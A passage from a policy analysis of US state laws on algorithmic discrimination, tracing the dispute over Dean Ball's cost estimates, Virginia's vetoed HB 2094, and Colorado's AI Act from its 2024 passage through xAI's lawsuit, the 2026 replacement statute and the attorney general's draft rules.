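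Ball's lower range seems to be a misreading. The 5–15% range that CEPS gives is the share of AI systems that the Commission expected to count as high-risk, not a rate of cost. The mistake spread to Rogers, who told readers of BillTrack50 that similar American laws could add 5–17% to corporate AI spending. Ball also relied on the low end of the range when he wrote that, even at that cost, the bills would be among the most significant technology policies of his lifetime.

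The CEPS estimate could be too low in other ways. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament who thought the Act's definition was expansive, challenged the assumption that only 10% of systems would be high-risk in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, whom an American company might well need just to find out whether a bill covered it. Ball rightly pointed out that the study predates ChatGPT, so it could not account for businesses using one model for many purposes. The study also estimates that having an outside body certify a system would add 10–14% to development costs, but the state bills have no such requirement.

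The figure is also based on the wrong requirements for Virginia. Most of the five fall on the company that builds a system, and none is the impact assessment, the most demanding paperwork that HB 2094 required of the company using it. A percentage of spending is a poor measure of that company's compliance costs. For a shop that pays $500 a year for a chatbot, 17% is $85, which would barely cover a lawyer's fee for reading the bill. Ball's number could therefore be far too low for that shop, even though it is far too high as an average across all AI spending.

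Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate for Virginia. State officials calculated that enforcement would need two lawyers and an investigator, at $425,475 a year. Thierer complained that no state agency had studied the cost to businesses, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about small firms. Their objection was reasonable, but it means that opponents who called the bill too expensive had no estimate of what it would cost businesses.

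### The harms, and the law already in force

Ball thought the benefits of these bills were modest, and his first example was facial recognition. He cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by the technology, "across thousands of arrests", and noted that the authorities dropped the charges in all eight cases. He knew of no study that compared this record with false arrests made without AI, but he bet that the AI systems did better.

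Eight is a minimum, since the newspaper could count only the cases that came to light. The example also has little to do with HB 2094, which placed no duties on government bodies and did not include arrests in its list of consequential decisions. Virginia's police could have kept using facial recognition as before, so the eight cases don't show whether the bill was worth its cost.

Ball's second example is stronger, and he called some of this literature "quite damning". Hospitals used software to pick out patients who needed extra care, and it used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the software ranked them as healthier than equally sick white patients. The researchers who exposed the problem in *Science* in 2019 calculated that fixing it would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

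An impact assessment might catch this kind of harm, while a lawsuit probably wouldn't. Patients whom the software passed over had no way of knowing it, and the hospital did not intend to discriminate. To find it, someone had to compare the software's scores with patients' actual health. A careful assessment would have included that comparison, though a company that only wanted to complete the paperwork could have left it out.

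But Virginia's final bill largely exempted hospitals as well. It did not apply to a health-care provider covered by federal privacy law if a clinician had to act on the AI's recommendation for it to take effect. The software's developer might still have had duties under the bill.

Youngkin, Thierer and Ball all argued that existing law was enough. Thierer told legislators that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal" under state and federal civil-rights statutes. Rogers describes one case that supports Thierer. An English-tutoring company paid more than $350,000 to settle with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission because its system rejected women over 55 and men over 60. However, that system used an explicit age limit, which is much easier to prove than a pattern a model has learned from data.

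In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. They show that existing law can reach a software vendor without proof of intent, which is a good argument for Ball's side. But the process is slow, and it took more than two years to decide who could take part.

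Soon after the veto, in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which made federal enforcement less dependable. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still bring these cases, so existing law gives victims a remedy if they can discover the discrimination and afford to sue. HB 2094 was meant to help people discover it, but the bill excluded people acting in an employment context, so most job applicants would have been no better informed.

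### Why EPIC welcomed the veto

Consumer groups opposed the bill for the opposite reason to Ball's. Before the final vote, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators, asking them to reject the bill unless they closed its loopholes. The two groups wanted the bill to cover workers, narrow its exemptions for whole industries and give people the right to sue. They also objected that a company could refuse an appeal if it decided an appeal was not in the consumer's "best interest". Consumer Reports (2025) also opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

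EPIC predicted in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies would simply decide the bill didn't apply to them, as it said many had done under New York City's hiring law. When Youngkin vetoed the bill, EPIC said it was "pleased" in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025).

EPIC's reading of the scope is mostly right, as the hiring and hospital examples show, but it went too far in claiming that companies could avoid liability for discrimination by completing the paperwork. The paperwork created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could rebut and which did not apply in suits under civil-rights law. The final text also required courts to read the exemptions narrowly and companies to prove that they qualified.

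If EPIC was right about how few companies the bill would bind, Ball's cost estimate was much too high for Virginia. Both criticisms could still be partly right, because a company might pay lawyers to establish that it was exempt, without any benefit to consumers. Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*, report that some critics expected this combination of heavy documentation and little practical effect.

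Maldonado had tried to satisfy both businesses and consumer groups. She won some business support, including testimony from Verizon (Miller, 2025, *High-risk AI bill passes in Virginia; consumer groups worry about loopholes*). But each concession to business gave consumer groups another reason to oppose the bill, and the governor still vetoed it.

### The other eight states

Ball expected the remaining bills to spread quickly. In February 2025 he predicted that AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history within a year or two without a major change of course. The precedent he had in mind was state privacy law. Nineteen states had passed privacy laws by then, most of them derived from a framework that Virginia adopted in 2021.

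Five of the year's discrimination bills, including those in Maryland and New Mexico, were dead or appeared to be by late March, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who supported strong bills, blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises, and denied that opinion had turned against regulation.

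California went furthest of the eight, through rules issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency. The rules, which received final approval in September 2025, cover automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain its role on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. They must also write risk assessments. The rules require much of the paperwork Ball objected to, but they impose no general duty of care to prevent discrimination. The duties to individuals apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business avoids them if a manager properly reviews each recommendation.

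Elsewhere, legislators turned to other AI risks. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of AI labs' safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this law and others in California and New York as moving American regulation closer to the AI Act. But these laws regulate the companies that build the most capable models, not employers or landlords.

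| State | Bill on Ball's list | Position in late March 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not yet filed; agency rules also pending | Bill pending | Agency rules requiring notices, explanations and risk assessments |
| Connecticut | SB 2 | Under threat of a veto | A new AI law in 2026, as Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reports |
| Illinois | SB 2203, which allowed private lawsuits | Introduced | A law on frontier-AI safety, with no discrimination duties |
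| Iowa | Not yet numbered | Introduced | No law on Colorado's pattern |
| Maryland | SB 936 | Dead or apparently dead | No law on Colorado's pattern |
| Nebraska | LB 642 | Introduced | No law on Colorado's pattern |
| New Mexico | HB 60 | Dead or apparently dead | No law on Colorado's pattern |
| Oklahoma | HB 1916 | Introduced | No law on Colorado's pattern |

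## Colorado: delay, lawsuit and repeal

Colorado's SB 24-205 was already law while other states argued over their bills. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, signed it in May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, quoted in The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend the law unless Congress overrode it first. He also objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. Ball made much the same objection to disparate impact eight months later.

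Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's law, had worked with James Maroney of Connecticut on identical bills as a framework for other states, until Connecticut's governor threatened a veto shortly before Colorado's final votes. Their work is the clearest case of the coordination Ball described, though they did it openly and appeared at the same online news conference that April.

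### Two years of failed amendments

In June 2024 Colorado Politics (2024) reported that some 200 business leaders had written to Polis with concerns about the law. That month Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in an open letter to revise the law, which Phil Weiser, as attorney general, would have had to enforce. Ball's campaign began in the autumn, after Colorado's leaders had promised to change the law.

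Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members and met six times between August 2024 and 31 January 2025. It included legislators, technology companies, a union lobbyist, consumer advocates and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, who gave the others a presentation on the law. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the disputed provisions by how hard they would be to settle. The hardest group contains the meaning of "substantial factor" and the duty of care, including whether to have one. The members therefore could not agree on which companies the law should cover or what those companies should have to do.

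Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, a bill to amend the law, with little more than a week left in the 2025 session. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), and delayed the most demanding parts of the law until 2027. Technology companies still opposed it, as did the Colorado Bankers Association, whose president feared that banks would have to notify a customer every time they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. On 5 May a Senate committee voted 5 to 2 to shelve the bill at Rodriguez's request.

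The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted." Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association replied, in effect, that no other state had such a law, because legislators elsewhere had postponed their bills or governors had vetoed them, as Virginia's had. Later that day Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, but legislators had run out of time.

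Polis tried again in August by calling legislators back for a special session. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*, they faced four rival AI bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Rodriguez's bill would have replaced the 2024 law with rules centred on transparency and disclosure. On Sunday 24 August he seemed to have a deal with consumer groups, unions and some technology companies, but it collapsed the next morning over how liable developers and deployers should be when their AI discriminates.

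Rodriguez blamed "big tech" and cut his bill down to a delay of the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off it in protest, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Polis signed the delay on 28 August. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, was by then willing to give up much of the paperwork Ball objected to, but he could not settle who would pay for the harm.

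### Federal pressure and Ball's White House post

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The rest of the bill became law and left a $750 million shortfall in Colorado's budget, which was the main reason Polis called the August session.

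During this fight, Ball worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser from April to August 2025, and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, published in July, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. This provision fits Ball's views, but also those of several more senior officials, and his work on the plan does not show that he proposed it.

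Writing on Hyperdimensional in September 2025, after leaving government, Ball proposed a form of federal preemption narrower than the moratorium. Congress would require the largest AI developers to be open about their safety practices, and in exchange would block several kinds of state AI law for three years, including laws on algorithmic discrimination. He still opposed those laws as strongly as before.

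In December 2025, four months after Ball left the administration, Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's law as "excessive State regulation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with the administration's deregulatory policy, though it could not repeal them.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

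In its complaint, xAI said it had designed its chatbot, Grok, to follow evidence and reason "without regard to political correctness", and that Colorado would force it to promote the state's ideology instead. To prevent discriminatory results, xAI would have to change Grok's training, instructions and answers, and it considers those answers protected speech. It also argued that the disclosure requirements compelled it to speak, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

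The argument about Grok's answers fits the statute badly. The duty of care applied to Grok only when someone used it in a decision about something like a job or a loan, and a developer had to guard only against risks from uses it had intended and contracted for. A Grok score that helps a bank refuse a loan looks more like part of the lending business than an opinion. The legislature had also provided that the law imposed no obligation that infringed freedom of speech, though a court might give little weight to such a general clause. The argument about disclosure is stronger, because every developer of a high-risk system had to publish a statement on how it managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, even if it rejected the state's definition of such discrimination.

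The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first court action to limit state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

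The department described that exemption too broadly. It covered AI used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, so an employer could have relied on it to advertise a job more widely, but not to prefer one finalist over another because of race. Other civil-rights laws still applied to anything the exemption covered. Even so, a state that lets companies recruit by race has to justify it, and the exemption was easier to challenge than the rest of the law.

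The department turned Ball's policy objection on disparate impact into a constitutional one. Ball had argued that counting unintentional discrimination made the paperwork necessary. The department argued that Colorado could not constitutionally require companies to prevent such discrimination, a claim Ball's argument did not depend on. The Future of Privacy Forum also thought the law appeared to cover disparate impact, so there was little dispute about its reach. But Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, which depends on existing civil-rights law. If making companies avoid such effects denies equal protection, the disparate-impact rules in federal employment law are also in doubt, a problem Justice Antonin Scalia raised in 2009.

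The court suspended the case on 27 April without ruling on any of this. Accounts of the suspension differ. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI had to file its next motion by 11 June.

Neither matches the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Weiser from starting any enforcement action or investigation, against xAI or anyone else. The bar covers violations up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, and also applies to any replacement law enacted in the same session. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules, not of the new statute.

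Chung granted a joint request, so the order does not suggest that xAI was likely to win. Weiser also gave up little. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the parties' motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law until his office had finished writing rules. A year earlier, he had asked legislators to delay the law.

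### The old and new laws compared

Work on the rewrite began before the lawsuit, though the suit may have hurried the legislature. A working group that Polis convened published a proposal on 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Rodriguez's new bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on 1 May and passed both chambers by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). (The cosponsor named Ball is Matt Ball, a state senator, not Dean Ball.) Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

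The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI in the decision | "Substantial factor": assists in the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
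| Risk program and impact assessments | Required, with a yearly check for discrimination | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, and testing for discrimination | Uses, data, limitations and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
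| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the AI's role; data sources on request |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years |
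| Time to cure | No guaranteed period | 60 days if a cure is possible, until 2030 |

Under the new law, companies will not have to look for discrimination, but they will still have to tell people about the AI. The right to an explanation is weaker than the table's headings suggest. Under the 2024 law, a rejected applicant could have demanded the principal reasons for the decision, while the new law requires only a description of the decision and AI's part in it. The rules on human review are more exact, requiring a reviewer who has training, authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and who does not simply accept the AI's output.

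The manager who has ChatGPT cut 400 job applications to 20 clearly falls under the new law. Ranking candidates can count as material influence, and the legislature expressly included job applicants. Her company must post a notice, write to the 380 people it rejected using ChatGPT, and offer them human review if that is commercially reasonable. It does not have to check whether ChatGPT screens out older applicants more often. OpenAI does not have to give the company documentation unless OpenAI marketed, configured or licensed ChatGPT for such decisions.

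The new law meets Ball's main objection by dropping the advance paperwork. It also addresses much of his complaint about the seven AI tools in hiring, because it excludes advertising, routine scheduling, and tools that only draft text or organise information for a person to review. Its exclusion for fraud prevention probably covers bot screening, and should reassure the bankers. That leaves the filter and the salary-setting tool, the two that most plainly affect an applicant.

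Ball's objection to regulating AI by its uses still applies to the new law. A company must still check each use of a general-purpose model against a list of decisions and exclusions, and the phrase "more than a minimal factor" leaves much room for legal dispute. But another part of the law is close to his preference for updating existing law. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own acts. The AI statute no longer defines algorithmic discrimination, but conduct that the anti-discrimination laws prohibit without proof of intent is still prohibited when a company uses AI.

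The remaining rights have close European counterparts. The EU AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, and gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role. EU privacy law lets people correct their data and ask for human intervention in fully automated decisions. Colorado's right to human review also covers partly automated decisions, but only to the extent commercially reasonable, which may remove much of the added protection. The phrase "narrow procedural task", Ball's best evidence of copying, remains in the new exclusions. But a European counterpart is weak evidence that a rule came from Europe, because American law has some of the same rules. Lenders in the US have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, and Colorado lets them use those federal notices if the notices also meet its own requirements.

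The 2024 law's duties formally began on 30 June 2026, because the new law does not replace them until January 2027. But the court order had already barred Weiser from enforcing them, so nobody saw what enforcement would cost or achieve. The law's defenders can fairly say that companies defeated it with predictions of its effects. Forseth had argued that workers were already subject to AI and "don't know when it's being used". The new law partly solves that problem. It also makes companies name the product and its developer on request, which could help someone like Derek Mobley decide whom to sue. But each of the 380 rejected applicants sees only their own rejection, and the new law does not require anyone to look for a pattern.

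### The fight over the attorney general's rules

Weiser's office published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a public hearing on 26 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed some revisions but objected to much of the rest. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on the Chamber's behalf that the draft went beyond the statute.

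Crenshaw objects mainly to a presumption about "materially influence". If an AI output concerns a person, the decision-maker reviews it, and the decision agrees with it, the draft presumes that the AI influenced the decision. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a loan officer who studies an application and independently reaches the same answer as the software, and this would happen more often with more accurate software.

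He has a point, since the statute requires the output to affect the outcome. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its staff independently reviewed substantial information. The company also has the evidence, which the rejected applicant usually lacks. A presumption makes it harder for companies to decide for themselves that the law does not cover them, as EPIC had feared they would in Virginia.

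The draft would also require companies to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers. Crenshaw notes that the statute refers to "types, categories, and sources", and argues that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. But listing only categories would make the word "sources" equally redundant. His better objection is practical. A company that doesn't hold the relevant data itself would have fifteen days to list every third party that does, which could be difficult when its vendor bought the data from someone else.

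The statute requires human review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, and who must consider the primary evidence and not default to the AI's output. Crenshaw understates this requirement when he writes that the reviewer needs only the training and the authority to override.

The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date when companies must comply with them. It also complains, as it did in Virginia, that officials have not estimated the cost to businesses. Weiser's office has kept the 1 January date but offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". It will have few staff to pursue other cases. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the law's first budget year, enough to pay for less than half of one full-time position, whereas Virginia's officials had expected to need two lawyers and an investigator.

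Weiser must adopt the required rules by 1 January 2027. If he does so on that day, xAI will have until 29 January to request its injunction, and Chung's order bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to two weeks after the court rules on that request. Companies will have legal duties at the start of 2027, but unless the court changes the order, Weiser will not yet be able to enforce them, and no other official has the power to do so.
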